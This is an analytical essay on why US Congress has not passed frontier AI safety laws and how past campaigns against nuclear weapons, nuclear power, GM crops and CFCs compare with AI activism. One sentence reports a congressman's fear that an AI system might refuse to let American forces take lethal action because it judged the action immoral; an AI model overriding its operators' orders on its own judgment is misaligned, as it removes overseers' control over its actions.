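A federal bill fails if opponents block it at any one veto point. Until January 2027 one of those points was the House's Republican leadership, which decides what comes to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson had refused to reconvene a bipartisan AI task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. In September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, Saxena reports. Eleven AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had yet reached the floor.

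Democrats will control that agenda in the new Congress. The table assumes that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote and that Democrats vote together. Its counts of Democrats, at least 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate, come from Lau and colleagues.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
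| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Some bills may be able to win four Republican votes in the Senate. Josh Hawley of Missouri, for example, has introduced legislation to make AI developers liable for harm. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because a quarter of Republican senators and about 18% of Republican representatives would have to defy their own president. Supporters would need one more Republican for each Democrat who voted no.

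President Trump remains in office until January 2029, and MeriTalk quotes him as recently saying he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his term for AI. Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but he could still veto an AI bill. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* suggests that adding AI rules to legislation Congress has to pass may be a better route. If the rules were in the annual defence bill, Trump would have to reject the whole bill to stop them. Republican leaders tried to use the 2025 defence bill in the same way to override state AI laws, but failed.

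That failure shows that veto points can hinder the industry as well as its critics. Veto points explain why a bill with majority support can fail in Washington, but they explain little about Britain, where a government with a majority in the Commons can pass almost any law it wants. The British government still has not used its majority to pass a frontier AI law. The EU has the strictest rules, even though its laws need the approval of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

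The election removed Republican control of the House agenda and left the 60-vote rule and the presidential veto in place.

### A few companies against a scattered public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with much at stake will often organise better than a large group whose members each have little to gain or lose. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $1 billion each and be worth $40 to each of 260 million American adults. The public would gain $10.4 billion, about twice what the companies would lose. But each company would have good reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while hardly any adult would have reason to take an afternoon to write to Congress. These numbers are invented, but most people's stake in a real frontier AI rule is hard to see.

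Critics think industry influence reaches the Democrats who are supposed to write the rules. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that the investor Ron Conway and his wife gave $58,000 to Representative Zoe Lofgren's two campaign committees. Lofgren sits on the House Democratic commission on AI and is about to lead the Science Committee. Leading the Future endorsed another commission member, Josh Gottheimer, though he had no primary challenger. MS NOW reports that Gottheimer told CNBC he would support a moratorium on state AI laws if states could still regulate matters such as harm to children.

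Donations like these do not show who persuaded whom. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley and has long worked with its companies, so donors may be supporting someone who already agrees with them. AI money also came from both sides of the debate over regulation. Valerie Foushee, a third member of the commission, was one of the top beneficiaries of Public First, which wants stricter rules.

This account explains the industry's defeats less well. Companies that wanted Congress to override state laws lost 99 to 1 in 2025, and the largest developers disagree with each other about regulation. The AI super PACs did little in contested general elections in 2026. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout".

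The election therefore weakened the idea that legislators must fear AI money, but it did less to reduce the value of donors' access to legislators. NDTV Profit notes that access can help donors block bills or win concessions, and many concessions concern details that few voters follow. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, said after winning that he had concerns about AI but wanted federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". A legislator who sincerely holds that view could also use it to weaken a bill.

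### If America slows down, will China lead?

Opponents of restraint argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States will lose its lead and someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. The Trump administration used competition with China to justify its December 2025 order against state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Liccardo told a conference in September 2026 that this was the argument he heard against safety rules. It also has some effect on voters, though how much depends on how pollsters word the question.

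Competition with China is a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The objection is much weaker against the laws American legislators have passed, because a company doesn't lose six months by publishing its safety plan or reporting an accident within 72 hours. Strict release rules would fall in between, depending on how long reviews took.

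Concern about competition can also be a reason to legislate. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, warned members of Congress in April 2026 that the country could lose its competitive edge if they did not act on key national security concerns, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Liccardo instead plans a bill to let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures, tests and ways of verifying them.

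In its own decisions, the administration has not treated China's progress as an overriding danger. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Even so, it is hard to argue that Washington can accept the risk of selling China advanced chips but not the risk of requiring incident reports from American laboratories.

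Fear of China affects both how many AI laws Congress will consider and which ones. In November both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Such restrictions limit Chinese companies' computing power but do not restrict what American laboratories can train.

A Republican lobbyist acknowledged afterwards that the election had hurt the China argument as a campaign message. But the strategic problem remains, and some new members take it seriously. Jace Yarbrough, a Texas Republican, wants to "beat China to the punch" on AI investment and development.

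### Supporters want different laws

At the House subcommittee's round table in April, members of Congress worried about AI for very different reasons. James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and William Timmons asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. Yassamin Ansari raised energy use and the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire feared that an AI system might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because it considered the action immoral, which is almost the opposite of what many safety campaigners fear.

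Their proposals vary just as much. After the election Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes federal safety standards and independent audits before release. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would hold developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Other Democrats favour a federal charter for AI companies, like those for banks.

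A majority can want regulation without agreeing on a bill. If 60% of legislators want a new law but split evenly between licensing, liability and audits, each approach is the first choice of only 20% of the chamber, though in practice many would accept their second choice. Disagreement causes more damage when one group's bill threatens something another group already has, as the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act did by proposing to override some state laws. Hendrix reports that Ted Lieu, who had led the bipartisan AI task force with the draft's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, was among the Democrats who rejected it as a basis for talks.

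There is also considerable agreement. According to Liccardo, both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups jointly urged Democratic leaders to give committee chairs only to members who would support binding safeguards, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from technology super PACs. Disagreement therefore helps explain why stricter measures have failed, but not why Congress has yet to pass the milder ones.

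The election may have made disagreement more important. Democrats could support incompatible bills while Republicans controlled the agenda, but from January they will have to choose which to bring to a vote.

### Committees protect their territory

A committee chair has power over the subjects assigned to that committee, and AI affects nearly all of those subjects. Splitting up Obernolte and Trahan's draft let the Science Committee approve its share in July, but the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where they still had not had a hearing in September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

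A single committee for AI could reduce the delay, but existing committee chairs would lose jurisdiction. In October Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, did not rule out a select panel on AI. In November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

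Lofgren told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*) that AI would be one of her three legislative priorities on the Science Committee, and Cantwell has her own plan for the Senate. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties. It can help write bills and build support for them, but it cannot send them to the floor.

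Rivalry between committees probably explains months of delay rather than years. Many large bills cross committee boundaries, and party leaders can overrule a chair if they care enough about the result. The election did not reduce the rivalry, and it brought in new chairs with jurisdictions to defend.

### Laws take longer than models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than five years before it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. A legislature that takes that long may write rules for systems that companies have already replaced. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat and the youngest member of Congress, told the April round table that he had no faith in Congress to put common-sense guardrails in place and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire".

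Liccardo thinks Congress is repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm before acting. Waiting is particularly risky if the harm is large and sudden, as safety campaigners fear it will be with AI.

Legislatures can act quickly when they want to. Congress passed the permitting law in nine weeks, and California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. A law can also let an agency update technical limits without a new vote. Slowness alone therefore explains little, and it often results from weak demand, veto points and competing committees.

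People also disagree about what the speed of AI development implies for regulation. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, criticised a plan to stop states from making certain rules for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Someone who feared premature regulation could use the same point to argue against writing detailed rules at all.

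### Good reasons to wait

Some legislators may have hesitated because they doubted that the proposed laws would work. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, told the same panel as Fiefia that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they can use to do it. He also said lawmakers had not yet defined what an AI audit should measure. CCIA's members have an interest in fewer rules, but an audit would prove little without a standard.

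Supporters of regulation see similar problems. Fiefia was unsure how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Alan Butler of the civil liberties group EPIC questioned whether existing federal agencies had enough expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

A rule can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 4×10²⁴ in 2028, well below the threshold. A legislator could reasonably wait for a better measure of risk.

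A gap between what the public supports in polls and what legislatures enact is not in itself a failure of democracy. Representatives are supposed to weigh costs that poll questions leave out, and a legislature that enacted whatever a passing majority wanted would make many bad laws. Some of the public's views on AI have also shifted considerably from year to year.

These doubts are better reasons for cautious laws than for no law. Congress could start by requiring incident reports, test audit methods before mandating them, or give the rules an expiry date. Doubt about premature rules is also hard to reconcile with attempts to stop states from regulating AI, since a law in one state can show whether a rule works before the whole country adopts it. The better argument for overriding state laws is the cost of complying with many different ones, which would justify a national standard but not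 an absence of rules.

Eleven of the bills had cleared a committee by the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September. That makes the delay harder to accept as careful deliberation than if Congress had debated the bills and voted them down.

### What could pass after the election

Voters made it riskier for politicians to ignore AI and less frightening to oppose the industry's super PACs, but did not give Democrats enough seats to overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own. Observers who disagree about regulation mostly expect slow progress. On the panel that Keith describes, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be very comprehensive.

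National Law Review rates bipartisan bills, such as those on children's online safety and chip exports, as the most likely to pass. It says comprehensive legislation might not pass without a major AI incident, though the Republicans' poor results could make some of them more willing to compromise.

Democrats can investigate AI companies without Republican votes, because congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. New York's deadline is longer, at 72 hours, but the state can fine companies that miss it, while no statute yet backs the House Democrats' request.

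## How the record compares with earlier movements against technologies

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman concludes that people have refused powerful technologies only for a while. In his account, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both gave way. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that a delay can be worthwhile even if the technology eventually spreads. He also thinks electricity and the printing press are the wrong comparisons for AI, because individual tinkerers developed them, while rich companies and competing governments are behind AI.

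Harrison looked instead for technologies that people had restrained despite powerful backers, and found several. Because he searched for successes, his list can show that restraint is possible but not how often protest achieves it. He had also taken part in AI protests and spent only two to four hours researching most of the cases.

### Four campaigns and what they won

The table compares three of his cases that involved large or disruptive protests with one, on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in which scientists and diplomats did most of the work. CFCs are chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer.

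| Campaign | Demand | Size | First mobilisation to binding rule | Did the rule last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze, United States | A US and Soviet halt to testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | About 1 million people in New York in June 1982 | 7 years (1980 to 1987), for a treaty that was not a freeze | Until the US withdrew in 2019 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Close the reactors | Over 200,000 people on one day in March 2011 | 27 years (1975 to 2002) | Weakened in 2010, restored in 2011; last reactors closed in 2023 |
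| Genetically modified (GM) crops, Europe | Keep them out of fields and shops | Small, disruptive protests | 3 years to an informal moratorium (1996 to 1999), 5 to stricter EU law | The moratorium lasted a few years; strict rules followed |
| CFCs | Ban them | Publicity and boycotts, few marches | 3 years to the first US ban (1974 to 1977), 13 to a treaty | Yes, and governments have tightened it |

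Several million Americans signed the nuclear freeze campaign's petitions, voters in nine states passed referendums, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution. None of this bound President Reagan, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. In 1987 they instead signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles.

In public, Reagan sometimes suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters and sometimes told the protesters, "I'm with you". A private remark from 1983 is better evidence of their influence. Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Harrison guesses that the protests raised the probability of Reagan's change of approach by 20 to 40 percentage points, and that of the treaties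 that followed by 5 to 15 points. The treaties also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and had his own reasons to want cuts.

German opponents of nuclear power took much longer. They occupied a reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and their movement helped create the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998. A phase-out became law in 2002, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives, a change that was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, huge crowds protested and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections. She announced a moratorium, and parliament approved a new phase-out. Germany kept to it even when energy prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine.

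Harrison puts the protests' effect on this outcome at 10 to 30 points. That may be too low if the movement also gets credit for helping to build the Greens, since without that party Merkel would have had less to fear from voters.

Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023), based on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians, describes how activists questioned the safety of GM crops for a decade while hardly anyone listened. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. GM crops had just arrived in Europe, and newspapers were also full of mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep, though neither was related to GM crops.

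Activists against GM crops dressed as superheroes to occupy Monsanto's headquarters, blocked ships and destroyed test fields, but Harrison found no marches of tens of thousands. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and all the major British chains did so within about a year. Farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations joined the campaign, and sympathetic parties held power in several countries. By 2018 European farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

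The campaign against CFCs began in 1974, when two chemists proposed that the chemicals could destroy ozone. Environmental groups publicised the danger and helped bring about the first American ban. After researchers discovered the ozone hole in 1985, governments agreed to large cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Scientists who advised the US government had pushed for a strict treaty, and the chemical company DuPont supported it, having realised it could profit from selling substitutes. By one estimate that Harrison cites, even acting alone, the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion from prevented skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion.

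A public boycott of spray cans may have helped persuade the British aerosol industry to support regulation, which made it easier to strengthen the treaty in 1990. Harrison thinks the protests made that strengthening only 1 to 10 percentage points more likely.

The most durable of the four rules was therefore the one that depended least on mass protest. The freeze campaign drew the largest crowd, and the treaty that followed it ended after 32 years. This counts against a strict reading of Suleyman's claim that containment needs public pressure, although the most durable treaty also had unusually favourable economics.

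### The 3.5% rule

Activists often judge a movement's size by the 3.5% rule, which comes from the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In its popular form, the rule says that nonviolent protests involving 3.5% of a population have never failed to bring about change (Robson, 2019, *The '3.5% rule'*).

The rule comes from Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's database of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had what they call a maximalist goal, such as overthrowing a government, expelling an occupier or winning territorial independence. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) explains that a campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included and had to achieve its goal within a year of its peak to count as a success. The American civil rights movement is missing because it did not try to overthrow the government.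 India's independence movement counts as only a partial success because Britain took more than a year to leave.

More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Chenoweth then compared attendance at each campaign's largest event with the country's population. According to Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, only attendance at that event counts towards the 3.5%.

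Chenoweth has warned against relying on the figure, describing it in the 2020 paper *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* as a description of past movements and a rule of thumb. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed decisively even though over 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most of the nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5%, and organisation, momentum and leadership probably matter about as much as size. The campaigns in the database also took place before anyone had heard of the rule, so a movement that aims for the number without first building wide support may not get the same result.

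Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as a second exception to the rule. It also reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010. Chenoweth thinks that governments have learned to keep their security forces loyal and that movements now rely too much on street protest. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026) finds that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy changes over time.

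#### What 3.5% would mean for AI

In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people, and in Britain it is about 2.4 million. The largest AI marches so far drew perhaps 350 people in San Francisco and 300 to 500 in London. An American march would have to be about 34,000 times as large to reach the 3.5% threshold, and a British one at least 4,800 times as large.

Even if British attendance doubled every seven months, roughly the rate PauseAI UK hopes for, it would take 13 doublings, or until late 2033, to grow from 300 people to the threshold of 2.4 million. The million marchers in the group's plan for victory would be only 1.4% of the population.

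The largest recent American protests also fell short. *As Americans Deepen Their Nonviolent Mobilization* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that an estimated 8 million people joined the "No Kings" rallies against the Trump administration on 28 March 2026. That was about 2.3% of the population, even though the opposition party's voters already supported the cause.

#### Why the rule fits a regulatory demand poorly

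A dictator who falls within a year of a huge demonstration has usually lost the support of soldiers, officials or business leaders. Campaigners for an AI law need votes in a legislature, not defections from the army. A government can pass the law and stay in power, so it has much less reason to resist than a regime trying to avoid being overthrown.

The four technology campaigns support this, since none came near 3.5%. The million people who marched for a freeze were about 0.4% of Americans, and the German marchers of March 2011 were about 0.3% of Germans. Extinction Rebellion took up Chenoweth's research. Matthews (2020), a member of the group, examined in *Social Movements and the Misuse of Research* whether findings about regime change apply to protest in liberal democracies. Harrison thinks the group brought Britain's pledge of net zero emissions by 2050 forward by one to three years,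 with crowds far smaller than 2.4 million.

Mobilizing 3.5% of the population might also achieve less for AI restraint than the rule suggests. Protesters can agree that a president must leave office, and everyone can see when he has left, but people who march to slow AI down may disagree about which laws they want.

In Chenoweth's cases, a large crowd was usually a sign of much wider support among people who stayed at home. Pollsters have already found wide support for AI restraint, so small marches are a sign that people give the issue low priority rather than that they disagree.

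### Does protest change votes or policy?

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where they already support the cause. Some economists get around this by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry. Rain keeps protesters at home, so if it is unrelated to local politics, a later difference in votes is probably due to the protest.

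The essay *Do Protests Work?* reviews natural experiments on the effects of protests. Its author had donated to PauseAI US and admits to hoping that protests work, but rejects some favourable evidence. One of the strongest studies concerns the Tea Party, the conservative movement that rallied across America in April 2009. Rain on the day of the rallies reduced the Republican share of the vote in a later election by about one percentage point. It did not predict the results of the 2008 election, held before the rallies, and rain on almost all of 627 other dates had a smaller effect. Democrats did not gain from the rain, so the rallies probably brought out more Republicans instead of changing people's minds.

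A study of the Tea Party protests estimated that each protester added about 12.6 votes. If an AI march were equally effective, 350 marchers would add roughly 4,400 votes. That could decide a close primary but would make little difference in a national election.

The study closest to a regulatory cause is about the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. People in places where it rained that day were less supportive of environmental protection in surveys from 1977 to 1993, and their communities had higher rates of birth defects in the 1980s. Rain on other days had no such effect. The result suggests that a demonstration can have lasting effects on people's health, presumably by reducing pollution, although the evidence on pollution was weak because only one of five pollutants showed a clear change.

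Other results are less reliable. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests also found an effect on votes, but the essay excludes it because weather appeared to matter in six of nine periods when it should not have. Rain failed to predict attendance at the 2017 Women's March, so researchers used a more complex combination of weather measures. They found that women's share of the vote rose by 12.7 points for each additional 1% of the population that marched. Estimates based on rainfall suggest that violent protests in the 1960s caused a backlash at the polls.

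The essay pools three studies of nonviolent protest and estimates an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points. One of the three, on Earth Day, measured attitudes instead of votes. With the violent protests included, the average falls to about 1.1 points, a result that chance could explain.

All of these protests were famous, and famous protests may be unusually effective. To avoid that problem, Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, began with almost every US protest from 2017 to 2022 and identified 14 waves, on subjects from gun control to immigration. They tracked online activity, opinion and votes before and after each wave, and compared areas with more protest to areas with less. The protests generated plenty of online activity, but with one exception their effects on opinion and voting were close to zero. The exception was the George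 Floyd protests, which shifted views on racial discrimination and increased Democratic votes. A later version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, also covers legislative policymaking.

Both sets of findings can be right if a few protests matter a great deal and most matter little. The second study is the better guide for a movement whose marches draw a few hundred people, because it did not select protests for their fame.

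Effects on policy are even harder to find. Giugni's *Useless Protest?* followed American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements over about two decades up to 1995. The movements had little if any effect on policy by themselves, and any effect depended on combining protest with favourable public opinion and allies in government. That matches the German and GM cases, in which Green politicians turned protest into law.

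One study found that US states with more environmental protest had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007, even after accounting for residents' ideology, while the number of environmental lobbying organisations had no significant effect. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for climate protests, cites the study in its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), as does Merriman in *We Need People Power to Address a World in Peril* (2023). The study cannot rule out that something else, such as a declining coal industry, made a state both cleaner and easier to organise in.

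### What carries over to AI

The campaign against GM crops succeeded partly because the law already required approval before a company could sell a new crop. In June 1999 five national governments refused to approve any more, which was enough to stop new crops across the EU. An American company needs no such approval to train a frontier model, so deadlock, which helped the opponents of GM crops, helps the company instead. Data centres are a closer match to GM crops because they do need permits.

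European governments could also set their own GM rules. Companies that faced a patchwork of national bans came to support a common standard, and that standard was strict. American states have begun to create a similar patchwork for AI, but Congress could override it with a weaker standard.

As with CFCs, only a few companies make the product, so a regulator would have few firms to watch. But DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, while AI companies have no safer product that would replace a frontier model. They also have more money. *Go Mobilize* argued in 2023 that there was reason for optimism because the AI industry had probably spent less on lobbying than biotech companies, which spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. That advantage has gone, since Leading the Future alone put at least $54 million into the 2026 elections. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism*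 objected that AI companies might one day spend tens of billions, and that policymakers see AI as more like the railways than like CFCs. Spending is still far below that, but the railway comparison fits the Trump administration's attitude fairly well.

AI campaigners have far more support inside the industry than protesters against genetically modified crops, who, as *Go Mobilize* observes, had no allies at Monsanto. Chenoweth's recent work suggests that small movements can win if they persuade the right people to defect, so support from AI employees could matter more than the size of a march. But most signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have not had to defect, because their employers endorsed it.

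The ozone treaty also involved both insiders and outside pressure. Harrison thinks the boycotts helped government scientists, and he expects protesters to help AI researchers in the same way. In 2023 he considered a lack of political allies the main obstacle to a pause. Campaigners now have allies such as Bernie Sanders and Alex Sobel, but neither holds executive office. In many of the countries that turned against GM crops, Green parties were in government.

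Public opinion on AI has also changed less than opinion on GM crops did. Opposition to GM crops rose by 18 to 30 points in three years in France, Greece and Britain, while American concern about AI was already high in 2023 and has hardly moved since. Harrison recommends stirring anger at named companies rather than arguing about the probability of extinction, because people mobilise more readily against an injustice than against a risk. Opponents of data centres have done roughly that, presenting electricity bills as the injustice.

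AI is harder to restrain because governments believe that slowing it alone would give a rival an advantage. A European country that refused GM maize gave up little, and a country that banned CFCs benefited even if others did not ban them. The nuclear freeze is therefore the closest match of the four. It suggests that a treaty is possible between rival great powers, but that protest in one country is not enough to bring one about. The 1987 treaty required a willing Soviet government and weapons that each side could count. An AI treaty would require a willing Chinese government and chips that each side could count.

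The other difference is that GM crops offered shoppers slightly cheaper food at best, whereas about half of American adults use chatbots. *Go Mobilize* replies that a pause on future models would let people keep using the current ones. That should limit the backlash against a pause at first, but it would grow if people came to expect better medical advice or scientific discoveries from later models.

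AI campaigners have not been unusually slow. The pause letter and PauseAI both date from 2023. Three years after German protesters occupied Wyhl, a nuclear phase-out was still more than two decades away. But AI campaigners may have unusually little time. If superintelligence is as close as Suleyman thinks, even the pace of the GM campaign, which followed a decade of activism that most people ignored, might be too slow. If a treaty took as long as the Montreal Protocol, counting from the pause letter, it would arrive in 2036.
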